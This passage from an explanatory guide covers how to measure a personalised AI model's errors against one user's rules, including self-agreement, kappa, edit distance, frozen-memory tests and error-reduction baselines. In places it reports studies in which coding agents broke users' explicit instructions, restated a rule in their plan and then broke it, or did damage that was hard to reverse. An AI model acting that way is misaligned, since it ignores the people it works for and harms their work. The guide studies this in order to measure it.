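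Chopra and colleagues compared Attune with an automatically improved prompt on three datasets that experts had already scored. When both received one example of each score, Attune matched the experts on 63% of patients against 46% for the prompt, 43% of essays against 31%, and 57% of product searches against 54%. But Attune led by 60% to 36% on the patients before it received any examples, so its advantage there came mostly from comparing records, not from learning what someone wanted. The examples were taken from the experts' scores, and no user took part.

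Eight domain experts then tried Attune on tasks from their own fields and rated the quality of its scoring 4.0 out of 5 on average. Most added or deleted a few criteria early on and rarely returned to the list. That quick trust is worrying because the criteria come from the reasons a language model gives for its choices, and Chopra and colleagues warn that these may not be what drove them. A user who accepts a plausible list could adopt the model's standard without noticing. Some participants were reassured when a criterion they had added matched none of the records, but this shows only that those records lacked the feature.

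Nobody has tested the three approaches against each other. For the analyst, old comments are probably the best place to start, because they record objections made during real work, before anyone suggested what to object to. Scoring new memos can then reveal criteria missing from the comments. The section on language models as stand-in judges covers whether a machine can apply the finished rubric reliably.

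### Standards that people can apply but not state

All three systems express criteria in words, but some standards are hard to put into words. One of 12 practitioners who tried an early version of Attune told the researchers, "I don't know how to phrase this." The analyst might reject "sales softened on the back of pricing" without being able to say whether they object to "on the back of" because it implies causation or just because it is ugly.

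The evaluator can use examples in place of a definition, recording a sentence the analyst rejected beside a near-identical one the analyst accepts, and varying one feature at a time until the verdict changes. After several similar cases, the evaluator can propose a rule and check whether it predicts the analyst's verdicts on new sentences. This check also catches plausible explanations that aren't the real basis for the verdicts. If no rule predicts the verdicts, the pairs of examples can serve as the record of the analyst's standard.

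An unexplained verdict can still identify a real error. But if the analyst would accept the same sentence next week, the verdict may not reflect any standard. This is also true of verdicts that come with a reason, and such inconsistency may partly explain the low scores on the single reviewer's comments. If the reviewer wouldn't make the same comment twice, no rubric could predict it reliably.

### Marking the same memos twice

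Self-agreement is how often a user gives the same verdict on the same output when asked again without seeing the first verdict. To measure it, the evaluator picks memos at random, removes all marks, shuffles the memos and returns them to the user after a delay. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) adds a useful precaution for tasks that compare two replies, which is to swap their order the second time.

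The delay needs to be long enough for the user to forget the first verdicts. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), which reviews the research, found two studies of how the delay affects consistency. People became steadily less consistent as the delay grew from a week to a month in one study, and less consistent as it grew from minutes to days in the other. Abercrombie and colleagues chose two weeks for their own experiment. Over a much longer delay, the user's standard could change (see the section on changing standards).

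Re-marking takes time, and Amidei (2020) notes in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* that tired people may relax their standards. Amidei's alternative needs only one session and checks for inconsistent preferences, such as preferring draft A to B and B to C but C to A. It works only for comparisons, though, and the analyst judges each memo separately.

Suppose the analyst re-marks 100 memos from month 1 after two weeks:

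| | Faulty the second time | Sound the second time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty the first time | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Sound the first time | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

The analyst repeated 85 verdicts (22 + 63), so the percentage agreement is 85%. Some of that would happen by chance. Someone who called a random 30% of memos faulty each time would repeat about 58% of the verdicts, since 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

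kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.64

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Bai and colleagues follow a common convention that counts 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" agreement.

Kappa also depends on how common faults are. In month 6 the analyst marked only 12% of memos as faulty. At that rate chance agreement is 0.79, so repeating 85% of verdicts would give a kappa of only 0.29. The analyst could be as steady as before and still get a much lower kappa. An evaluator should therefore report the whole table and not compare kappas from months with very different fault rates.

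### The noise ceiling

The analyst's inconsistency limits how well any model can predict the analyst's marks. Suppose the analyst has a settled view of every memo, and each marking departs from it with probability e. If slips are independent and equally likely in either direction, two markings disagree when exactly one of them is a slip:

2e(1 − e) = 0.15, so e ≈ 0.08

A model that always predicted the user's settled view would therefore match a single marking only about 92% of the time. If a developer reports 97%, the training data may have included those marks. With only 100 memos, chance could move the 85% by about seven points either way, so the true ceiling could be between roughly 87% and 96%.

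Slips may not be equally likely in both directions. Someone checking for undated sources is more likely to miss one than to imagine one. Of the 29 memos that the analyst marked as faulty the second time, the analyst had also marked 22 (76%) as faulty the first time. If every slip were a miss, the analyst would be missing about a quarter of the faulty memos on each reading. About 40 of the 100 memos would then really be faulty (30 × 29 / 22), and the ceiling would be about 90%. Re-marking alone can't show whether slips go both ways or are all misses. Planted errors, which are faults an evaluator adds on purpose, can help, as the section on users who stop checking explains.

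Marking each item more than once raises the ceiling. If slips are independent and each marking has an 8% chance of being wrong, the majority verdict of three markings is wrong only about 2% of the time. The analyst could mark a small test set three times instead of marking a large one once.

Agreement with numerical scores has a similar ceiling. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the standard result from test theory that the highest possible correlation with an observed score is the square root of that score's reliability. If the analyst scored the same memos twice on a scale of 1 to 10 and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.64, even perfect predictions of the analyst's settled scores would correlate at about 0.8 with either set.

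### The "magic barrier"

Long before chatbots, research on recommender systems suggested that people's inconsistency may limit how accurately a system can predict what they will like. In 1995, Hill and colleagues showed that people rate the same film inconsistently at different times. By 2004, many new algorithms had an average error of about 0.73 points on a five-point scale, and fully tuned algorithms performed about equally well. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004) suggested that the field might be reaching a "magic barrier" set by natural variation in people's ratings.

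Later researchers measured it by asking people to rate things again. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* did this with members of a commercial film site. For the usual measure of error, root-mean-square error, the formula is:

magic barrier = √(average variance of a person's repeated ratings of the same item)

If everyone wavered evenly between three and four stars, the best prediction would be 3.5. It would always be off by half a star, so the barrier would be 0.5.

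In *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) had 67 people rate film and television trailers five times, with other trailers in between to interfere with memory. People gave a trailer the same rating all five times in about 35% of cases. The paper puts the magic barrier, the lowest prediction error achievable when users rate inconsistently, at 0.73 stars, but the calculation left out the cases where ratings never changed. Including them would lower it to about 0.58.

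Jasberg and Sizov also found that better systems are harder to tell apart. Near the barrier, most of the remaining error comes from the raters, which makes small improvements hard to detect. They compared three simulated recommenders, one of which was designed to be the best possible, and even that one didn't always come first when they repeated the ratings. The analyst would face the same problem in choosing between two models that match a single set of marks 90% and 91% of the time.

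### How steady people are

Language researchers usually measure whether different people agree, but rarely check whether each person agrees with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 that reported self-agreement. More than half of those were about machine translation.

The researchers then had 16 people label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The four tasks included spotting offensive language and judging sentiment. On average, people repeated 74% of their labels, and the steadiest person repeated only 82%. The researchers had chosen texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so people are probably steadier on ordinary texts.

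Narrow rules can produce far more consistent judgments. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents full of stock phrases. When the same words came up again weeks or months later, the expert repeated more than 99% of the decisions without any record of the earlier ones. However, the expert was correcting a computer's analysis, and similar suggestions may have encouraged similar decisions.

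Self-agreement can also vary from rule to rule. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description* (2026), annotators marked errors in the same AI-written descriptions of video clips twice. For Italian, kappa was 0.66 for English-sounding phrasing but only 0.19 for missing names. The samples were small, but these figures are a good reason to calculate self-agreement separately for each of the analyst's rules. An overall figure of 85% could hide near-perfect agreement about dates and frequent changes of mind about causal words.

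A person may also know where a problem is but describe it differently each time. Shvets (2026) studied something similar in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*. One expert reader divided English translations of three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact", "disruption" or "return". The reader did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart.

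| Myth | Kappa for where segments begin | Kappa for their functions |
|---|---|---|
| Inanna and Enki | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Inanna's Descent | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Gudea | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The reader divided the texts in similar places but often gave the pieces different functions. In two of the myths, the reader went through much the same sequence of functions each time but often started one a step earlier or later. So a low kappa doesn't always mean that someone is answering at random.

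Shvets was the only human reader and had also designed the scheme. The labels had names but no definitions, which probably made them harder to apply consistently. In Gudea, even the boundaries changed, with about half moving between readings. Shvets noticed the one-step pattern before designing the test for it, so that result needs confirmation on new texts. Shvets also did not do a second reading after a short gap, which might have shown whether the reader's interpretation had changed over months or the labels were ambiguous all along.

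Shvets suggests that the gap between steady boundaries and unsteady labels could help identify AI-written annotations passed off as human, because three language models did not consistently show this gap. One reader is too little evidence for that. The result still suggests testing separately whether the analyst, judging a memo again, gives the same verdict, finds the error in the same place and cites the same broken rule.

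### Slips, ambiguity and "undecided"

The analyst may have changed verdict on the 15 memos by mistake, in which case more careful marking would help. If the rules don't determine a verdict for those memos, the rules need to be improved.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling errors into those caused by a difficult item, by a person's lasting tendencies and by passing conditions such as tiredness. It also allows for tasks in which each person has their own correct answer. For a personalised model, the analyst's lasting tendencies are part of the standard, so only difficult memos and passing conditions are left to explain the changed verdicts.

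Agreement figures alone may not separate ambiguous texts from subjective ones. Abercrombie and colleagues expected people to contradict both themselves and each other on ambiguous texts, but only each other on subjective ones. They asked two researchers to label the texts as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward. The researchers often disagreed, and their final labels didn't explain the pattern of people's agreement with themselves and each other.

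The evaluator can learn more by having the analyst mark the 15 disputed memos twice more, on separate days and mixed in with others so that they don't stand out. If the original disagreements were independent slips, the two new verdicts should match on about 13 of the 15. If the analyst's verdicts on these memos are effectively random, they should match on only seven or eight. The analyst can then reread each memo with the rules open. A comment such as "I missed that" suggests a slip, while "It depends what you count as an experiment" suggests a gap in the rules.

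The evaluator should keep the marks from the rereading alongside the first set, because a second look can change how people judge. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts again for how subjective they were. Each annotator's new scores agreed more closely with the other's new scores than with their own earlier ones, so the change was not all random.

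Some memos should stay undecided. In an earlier example, a pricing rule took effect in only some regions by accident. The rule about causal words doesn't say whether that counts as an experiment, so a forced verdict would record a guess. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) makes a related distinction between mistakes and plausible variation, where more than one label may be correct.

Suppose the analyst settles nine of the 15 disputed memos, five as faulty and four as sound, and leaves six undecided. With the 22 memos judged faulty both times, the total is 27 faulty, 67 sound and six undecided. The evaluator can report an error rate of 27% to 33%, depending on how many of the undecided memos are faulty. If the analyst later adds an exception for accidental experiments, the evaluator can ask the analyst to judge the six memos again. The evaluator should also track the number of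 undecided memos, because a busy analyst could use the label to avoid difficult decisions.

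## Counting errors from corrections and edits

An evaluator can start to count errors once they have written rules and a rough idea of how consistently the analyst applies them. The result depends on what counts as one error, what the evaluator divides the count by, how much weight a serious error gets, and which of the user's actions count as reporting an error. Changing any of these can change the result even if the model stays the same.

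### Units and denominators

In the running example, the sentence "The price rise cost us 4,000 customers, according to the sales survey" has three faults. An evaluator who counts faulty outputs would record one, the memo. An evaluator who counts faulty claims might record two, one about how many customers left and one about why. An evaluator who counts broken rules would record three.

*MDP-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to follow several instructions at once, defines one score for whole outputs and another for single rules:

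hard success rate = share of outputs that keep every rule

soft success rate = average, over all outputs, of the share of rules that each output keeps

Suppose a new draft adds the range and the date but still has "cost us". Its soft score rises from 0 to 2/3, while its hard score stays at 0. The hard rate makes sense if a single fault stops the analyst from sending a memo, and the soft rate is better for tracking partial progress. The running example uses a hard count, so 60 faulty memos in 200 give a hard success rate of 70%.

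Claims are the most awkward unit, because someone has to decide where each one starts and ends. Lommel and colleagues reported that even trained linguists disagree about where an error begins.

The denominator matters most for rules that apply only some of the time. The rule about causal words is irrelevant to a memo that doesn't link two events. Suppose the analyst's records for that rule look like this:

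| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All memos | 200 | 200 |
| Memos that link two events | 50 | 25 |
| Memos that break the rule | 20 | 10 |
| Violations as a share of all memos | 10% | 5% |
| Violations as a share of memos that link two events | 40% | 40% |

The analyst now sees half as many causal errors, but the model is no better at avoiding them. The error rate over all memos helps estimate how much correcting the analyst will have to do. To judge the model, the evaluator needs the error rate over only the memos where the rule applied.

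The same issue arises with real data. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands themselves. Of all the code the agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in the programmers' saved work. The figure rises to 65.4% if the denominator excludes code the agents later replaced themselves.

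An evaluator can put off these choices by recording, for every memo and every rule, whether the memo followed the rule, the memo broke it, the rule did not apply, or the analyst was undecided. The evaluator can then calculate any of the output and rule rates above.

### Severity

Evaluators usually weight errors by severity, because a false causal claim could lead a company to reverse a sensible price rise, while an undated source may waste two minutes of a reader's time. The European Parliament, for example, gives a critical translation error 30 times the weight of a minor one.

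Suppose 55 of the analyst's 60 faulty memos in month 1 had only minor faults and 5 had a grave one. In month 6, 10 had only minor faults and 14 had a grave one. The number of faulty memos fell from 60 to 24. But if a grave fault counts as much as ten minor ones, the weighted total rose from 105 to 150, and if it counts as much as three, the total fell from 70 to 52. The totals are equal at a weight of five, so the analyst's choice of weight determines whether the model appears to have got better or worse. The analyst should choose the weights before looking at the results, and also report the minor and grave counts separately.

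People also disagree about which faults are serious. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two researchers graded the damage in 100 episodes where a coding agent had gone wrong. They gave the same grade 71% of the time, and a language model matched their final, agreed grades 64% of the time. The same model then graded all 16,118 episodes in the study, rating 90.5% as having only wasted effort or reduced trust and 11 as having done damage that was hard to reverse. When grave errors are this rare and are weighted heavily, a few wrong grades can change the total more than a real change in the model being evaluated would.

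### Marks, complaints and edits

An analyst who finds an undated source in the model's memo can mark the memo as faulty, type "date, please" in the chat, or add the date. An evaluator who adds up marks, complaints and edits may count the same fault three times, but will miss some faults by counting only one of these.

Tang and colleagues used a language model to read 20,574 real sessions and pick out episodes in which a programmer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded almost half of these because the conversation didn't support them. The most common problem in the remaining episodes (38%) was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction.

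That share is probably too high. The count leaves out programmers who silently fixed the code themselves, and Tang and colleagues point out that some errors are more likely than others to go unmentioned. Programmers tend to complain when the model breaks an instruction, but may just fix a small coding mistake by hand. The analyst may likewise complain about causal claims but type in missing dates without comment, in which case a count of complaints would leave out the date errors.

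The error count also depends on how a complaint is defined. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Tang and colleagues found only about five complaint episodes per 100 user messages in command-line sessions. Most of those sessions came from an earlier release of the dataset Baumann and colleagues used, so much of the gap may come from what each team counted. Baumann and colleagues classified every prompt, so three complaints about one fault count three times. Tang and colleagues grouped related messages into one episode and dropped doubtful cases.

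### Edit distance

Edits are attractive as a source because users make them anyway. The standard way to measure them is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The units can be characters, words or tokens. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of the draft and the first j words of the edited version, then D(i, j) is the smallest of:

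- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes a word
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts a word
- D(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if the two words differ, which keeps or replaces a word

A computer starts from empty texts, where the distance is just the number of words on the other side, and works up to the full ones. Here are two edits the analyst might make, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

| Draft | Edited version | Distance |
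|---|---|---|
| The price rise caused the fall in sales. | The price rise preceded the fall in sales. | 1 |
| The survey ran in March 2026 and covered 900 customers. | In March 2026, the survey covered 900 customers. | 5 |

The first edit replaces one word and removes a serious error. The second makes five changes: it deletes "the", "survey" and "ran", replaces "and" with "the", and inserts "survey". These changes are only cosmetic, since the draft already followed every rule. Dividing the number of changes by the draft's length still gives the cosmetic edit a higher error score, 0.5 compared with 0.125.

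*MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from science. Changing an experiment's temperature from 273 K to 298 K is an edit distance of two characters, but the writer may have to check the laboratory records first.

### Edit distance and editing time

Edit distance works better as a measure of editing effort. In *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, Devatine and Abraham (2024) had Claude 3 Sonnet answer 200 French accounting questions without seeing the reference answers. Four accounting experts then each corrected all 200 replies with access to the reference answers, and the researchers timed every edit.

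They compared Levenshtein distance with several other measures, including a new one based on file compression. Compression software saves space by pointing back to passages that have already appeared. The new measure counts how many extra pieces the software needs to describe the edited text once it has processed the draft. Moving a paragraph adds only a few pieces, although Levenshtein distance would count nearly every character. These are the correlations with editing time:

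| Measure | Compared with the draft | Compared with the draft and reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compression distance | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Translation Edit Rate | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.62 | −0.62 |

ROUGE-L's correlation is negative because it measures similarity. The right-hand column allows for experts who pasted in parts of the reference answer, which takes little time but changes a lot of text. Even after allowing for pasting, Levenshtein distance accounts for less than half of the variation in editing time (0.68² = 0.46).

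Compression may not have the same advantage for other kinds of editing. Fang and colleagues found correlations of 0.59 for Levenshtein distance and 0.58 for compression in logs of people revising AI suggestions. Their own measure, which gives more weight to changes of fact and meaning, had a correlation of 0.69.

Edit counts miss the time users spend deciding whether text needs changing. The analyst still has to read a memo that ends up unedited, even though its edit distance is zero. In *Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues, 2025), professional editors corrected the grammar of several thousand sentences. The number and type of edits predicted their time with a correlation of only about 0.57, partly because deciding whether a sentence needed correcting also took time.

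Editing time measures how long a fault takes the user to fix, not how much harm it would do. An analyst who notices that the word "caused" is wrong can replace it in a second, even if leaving it in would have done serious harm.

Users may also stop editing before a text matches how they would write it themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts for tasks where their personal style mattered to them. By the study's measures, the edited texts were still closer in style to AI writing than to the participants' unaided writing, although participants often felt that the texts represented them. If style is a matter of taste, that feeling may be all that counts. But the analyst can be satisfied with a memo and still have left its sources undated.

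### Edit cost as a score

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) uses edit distance as the main score for a personalised writing assistant. In its framework, PRELUDE, the assistant works through 200 rounds. In each round, it receives a document to summarise or notes for an email, writes a draft and gets back the user's edited version. The assistant's score is the Levenshtein distance in tokens between the draft and the edited version, added up over all rounds.

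The CIPHER method uses a language model to turn each substantial edit into a short description of what the user seems to want, such as bullet points or a formal tone. For each new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents and adds their descriptions to the prompt.

GPT-4 simulated the user, with a hidden set of preferences for each type of document. It first checked whether a draft satisfied them and edited only the drafts that didn't. Without that first step, GPT-4 edited every draft, including good ones.

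| Total edit cost over 200 rounds | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that learns nothing | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Best version of CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Assistant told the true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Gao and colleagues report these as reductions of 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The bottom row is a useful reference point because even an assistant that knew the preferences needed some correction.

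These figures measure the amount of editing, not the number of faulty drafts. The share of drafts that GPT-4 left unedited rose only slightly over the 200 rounds. Much of the reduction in editing therefore came from smaller edits to drafts that still needed correcting. An evaluator who counted faulty drafts would probably have seen a smaller improvement.

The size of the edits also depended on the editor. In a small check, three people edited a mix of 20 summaries, following preferences the researchers gave them. Their edits to CIPHER's summaries came to an average total of 211. Even if only half of the summaries were CIPHER's, that is about 21 per summary, compared with GPT-4's average of 165. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but GPT-4 seems to have edited much more heavily than the people did.

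### A formal model of editing

Two members of that team returned to the problem in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026). This time they used edits to train the model itself. They treat the user's edits as partly random, because the same person might edit the same draft differently on another day. For a request x, a draft y and an edited version y′, the cost of the draft is:

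c(x, y) = average edit distance between y and y′, over all the edits the user might make

A model's cost is the average of c over requests and drafts. The ideal model minimises this cost plus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the user changes nothing, which the paper calls an "empty edit", the distance between the draft and the edited version is zero.

To prove how much data different training methods need, Misra and colleagues make an assumption about how people edit. For any two versions A and B of a text:

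(chance of editing A into B) / (chance of editing B into A) = (ideal model's probability of B) / (ideal model's probability of A)

Suppose A and B are the same memo, except that A has "caused" where B has "preceded". If the ideal model is four times as likely to write B as A, the user must be four times as likely to change A into B as to change B into A. So users can sometimes make a text worse, as long as they improve it more often and in the right proportion. The paper also assumes that the user always has some chance of turning a draft into the best possible version in a single edit.

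Edit cost defines the ideal model, so the ideal model may not follow the user's rules. A fault that the user never edits adds nothing to the edit cost, so a model can have that fault and still count as ideal.

Misra and colleagues tested what happens when users fix only some of a draft's faults. They simulated a "strong" user, who edited each draft to meet every preference, and a "weak" user, who dealt with a random few preferences each time. They trained a small Llama model on 20,000 summaries edited by one user or the other, then tested it with the strong user. They divided edit distance by the length of the draft, so a score near 1 means there were about as many changes as words in the draft.

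Before training, the model scored 0.95. Training it to imitate the strong user's edited versions lowered the score to 0.54, but imitating the weak user's left it at 0.93. Adding a second training signal, that each edited version was better than its draft, lowered the scores to 0.21 for the strong user and 0.36 for the weak user. An analyst who corrects only the worst fault in each memo is a weak user in this sense. The edited memo is better than the draft but still a poor example of a correct memo.

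The untrained model's score also fell from 0.95 to 0.85 when a different language model played the user. Changing the simulated user can therefore look like a small improvement in the assistant.

Gao et al. and Misra et al. both give an unedited output a penalty of zero. This was reasonable in the PRELUDE simulation, because GPT-4 checked every draft before deciding whether to edit it. In an office, the zeros would include memos that the analyst skimmed, threw away or never opened (see the section on users who stop checking).

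### Checking rules directly

An evaluator can avoid these problems with edits by checking each output against the user's rules. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this to test whether AI agents act on corrections they have already received.

The researchers started with 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. The transcripts contained 142 cases in which the agent went against a correction from the user. The researchers turned 19 of these cases into test tasks and removed the user's rule from each prompt. They wrote 29 checks for the results, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files before finishing. They used the other 123 cases as material for the agents' memory.

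Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions:

| What the model had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| Relevant rules, as text in the prompt | 54.0% |
| All rules, as text in the prompt | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, with explicit tests applied during the work | 70.1% |

With Mem0, the models still failed 57.5% of the checks. Putting every rule in the prompt raised compliance to only 55.0%, so failure to find the right memory was only part of the problem. Some models repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. Zhou and colleagues call this the "access–compliance gap".

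The checks come from a single user, and with 29 checks and six models, one percentage point is fewer than two verdicts. The difference between 54.0% and 55.0% is therefore not meaningful, though the rise to 70.1% is much larger. One researcher labelled the checks and another audited them, so the percentages measure compliance with the researchers' reading of the user's rules, which may differ from the user's own.

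The team built TellOnce to close the gap. Suppose the analyst types, "You forgot the survey date again. Always date your sources." TellOnce classifies this as either a lasting rule or one that applies only to the current memo. It then identifies the rule's scope and exceptions, and compares it with the stored rules so it can update an old one instead of adding a duplicate.

Next, the system tries to write a test for the rule. A short program can check a word limit, but deciding whether a phrase implies causation takes a language model. The system tries each test on three to nine made-up examples, which a separate model call labels without seeing the expected answers. If the test still fails after three rounds of changes, the system keeps the rule as written guidance if it is clear and sets it aside if it is ambiguous.

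In later tasks, TellOnce selects the rules that apply, shows them to the model and tests the model's work. It can block an action or send the work back for up to three revisions before the user sees the result.

### Testing with frozen memory

The main experiment had a learning phase and a test phase. In the learning phase, simulated users with hidden preferences could correct the model once per question, and each memory system stored what it learned. For the test phase, the researchers froze the memory, so the systems could read it but not change it. They then gave the models new tasks, with no corrections and no answers to the models' questions.

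Freezing the memory isolates the effect of corrections made before the test. If users had kept correcting the model during the test, it could have scored well by fixing each fault after someone pointed it out. Corrections made in earlier test tasks would also have improved its results on later ones.

The tasks came from two existing benchmarks, ClawArena and the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. The violation rate is the share of all questions on which the model clearly broke at least one preference. Questions where no preference applied, or where the evaluator was unsure, count as free of violations.

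The table compares TellOnce with a model that had no memory between tasks and with PGMem, the best of the other memory systems at following preferences. Task score is the percentage of questions whose answers passed the benchmark's own test.

| Benchmark and model | Violations: no memory | Violations: PGMem | Violations: TellOnce | Task score: no memory | Task score: TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
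| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 34.7% | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% | 77.8 | 78.5 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 68.8% | 74.0 | 72.9 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 13.6% | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% | 53.7 | 53.4 |

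Compared with no memory, TellOnce cut preference violations by 23 to 65 percentage points, while task scores moved by less than two points in either direction. On ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory got 78% of the questions right and violated a preference on every one of them. Task scores alone would have shown almost no difference between a model that ignored its user's preferences and one that mostly followed them.

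The lower rates on MemoryArena don't show that the models followed preferences better there. Fewer preferences may have applied to travel plans, and the denominator includes questions where no preference applied.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how much the checks added. With GPT-5.6 Luna on ClawArena, giving the model the relevant learned rules as text reduced violations to 49.8%, and testing and revising its work reduced them further, to 34.7%. On MemoryArena, text alone did nearly as well as the full system. Learning the right rules accounted for most of the improvement in these cases, but not for Claude Haiku 4.5 on ClawArena, where violations were still at 84.7% with text alone.

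The experiment's greatest weakness is that it used simulated users instead of real ones. In a check against 790 moments from the work histories of five AI researchers, the simulation identified 95% of the moments when the person made a correction. But its correction reflected the same preference as the person's only 67% of the time.

The scoring has a related problem, because GPT-6 Luna played the simulated users, ran TellOnce's checks and judged the final violations. The judge didn't see which system had produced an output or what the checks had found. But if GPT-6 Luna tends to overlook a certain kind of fault, it could miss it both in TellOnce's checks and in the final count. This would favour TellOnce, the only system in the comparison that used GPT-6 Luna to check and revise its work.

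The analyst could avoid both problems with a frozen-memory test. They would set aside 50 real requests, switch off memory updates and have the model draft all 50 memos before giving any feedback. They would then check every memo against the three rules, noting where each rule applied. A memo with an undated source would count as an error even if the analyst would normally have simply added the date.

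## Calculating an error-reduction rate against a fair baseline

An evaluator who has counted errors in two periods can report how far they fell. The error-reduction rate is the fall as a share of the starting rate:

error-reduction rate = (old rate − new rate) / old rate

For the analyst, whose faulty memos fell from 60 in 200 to 24, this gives (0.30 − 0.12) / 0.30 = 0.60, a relative reduction of 60% and an absolute reduction of 18 percentage points. Both figures are worth reporting, because a fall from 1% to 0.4% is also a 60% reduction but would spare the analyst only about one faulty memo in 200, compared with 36 in the example.

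Personalisation has reduced errors only if the error rate is below the baseline, meaning the rate the analyst would have seen without personalisation. The obvious choice, the month 1 error rate, is often a poor estimate of that baseline. For now, this section assumes that the analyst notices every fault and applies the same standard in both months.

### The margin of error

A model that produces faulty memos 12% of the time will average 24 in a month of 200 memos, but the count will vary between 15 and 33 in about 95% of such months. Compared with the 60 in month 1, those counts would mean reductions of 75% and 45%. Month 1's count also varies by chance.

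To allow for both, statisticians use the risk ratio, which is the new rate divided by the old one (0.12 / 0.30 = 0.4). The reduction is 1 minus this ratio. They work with the ratio's logarithm, because on a log scale halving and doubling are equally far from no change. Its standard error is:

√(1/24 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/200) = 0.22

The logarithm of 0.4 is −0.916, and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −1.347 to −0.485. These convert back to risk ratios of 0.26 and 0.62, so the 95% interval for the reduction is about 38% to 74%.

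The largest term under the square root, 1/24, comes from the smaller count, so the relative reduction gets harder to measure as the model improves and makes fewer errors. Many users would have at most a quarter of this data. With exactly a quarter (15 faulty memos in 50, then 6 in 50), the reduction would still be 60%, but the interval would run from 5% to 83%.

The formula also assumes that the memos are independent. If ten memos draw on the same survey and the model leaves out the survey's date each time, the analyst has seen one mistake ten times, and the true interval is wider than the one the formula gives.

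### Easier memos

The interval allows only for chance, so it doesn't help if the work itself changed. Suppose half the memos in month 1 were hard, such as forecasts with many estimates, and half were easy. By month 6 only 40 of the 200 were hard:

| | Month 1: memos | Month 1: faulty | Month 6: memos | Month 6: faulty if the model hadn't changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100 | 45 (45%) | 40 | 18 |
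| Easy | 100 | 15 (15%) | 160 | 24 |
| All | 200 | 60 (30%) | 200 | 42 (21%) |

With no improvement, the analyst would have seen 42 faulty memos, an apparent reduction of 30%. It is fairer to compare the 24 faulty memos in month 6 with the expected 42, which gives a reduction of 43%. That figure is less certain than the original 60% because the 42 is an estimate from month 1. A rough 95% interval for the 43% reduction is 9% to 64%.

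Even the 43% applies only to month 6's mix of work. If the model had not improved on hard memos, 18 of the 24 faulty memos would be hard and 6 easy, which puts its error rate on easy memos under 4%. On month 1's half-and-half mix, it would then produce about 49 faulty memos in 200, a reduction of only 19%. An evaluator should therefore report hard and easy memos separately, and decide which requests are hard before seeing the drafts, since a memo that went wrong is likely to look hard afterwards.

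The mix can also shift the other way. If users get better at asking, their error counts can fall without any change in the model. Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users of Claude attempted higher-value tasks than newcomers and were also more likely to get a successful response, with Claude judging which conversations had succeeded. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the gap was about five percentage points, or four after adjusting for task, model, country and type of use. But the study compared different people, and newcomers whose requests kept failing may have left before becoming experienced users.

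### A bad first month

People often start to personalise a model when its mistakes have become annoying, so the month they use as a baseline is often unusually bad. Suppose the analyst had used an unpersonalised model for a year, and 24% of its memos were faulty on average. The monthly count would average 48 in 200, but chance alone would bring the worst of the 12 months to about 58. If the analyst personalised the model after that month, the count would probably fall back towards 48. A fall from 58 to 48 would look like a 17% reduction in errors even if personalisation did nothing.

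Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The evaluator can avoid most of it by averaging several earlier months and leaving out the month that prompted the change.

### Tasks that users give up on

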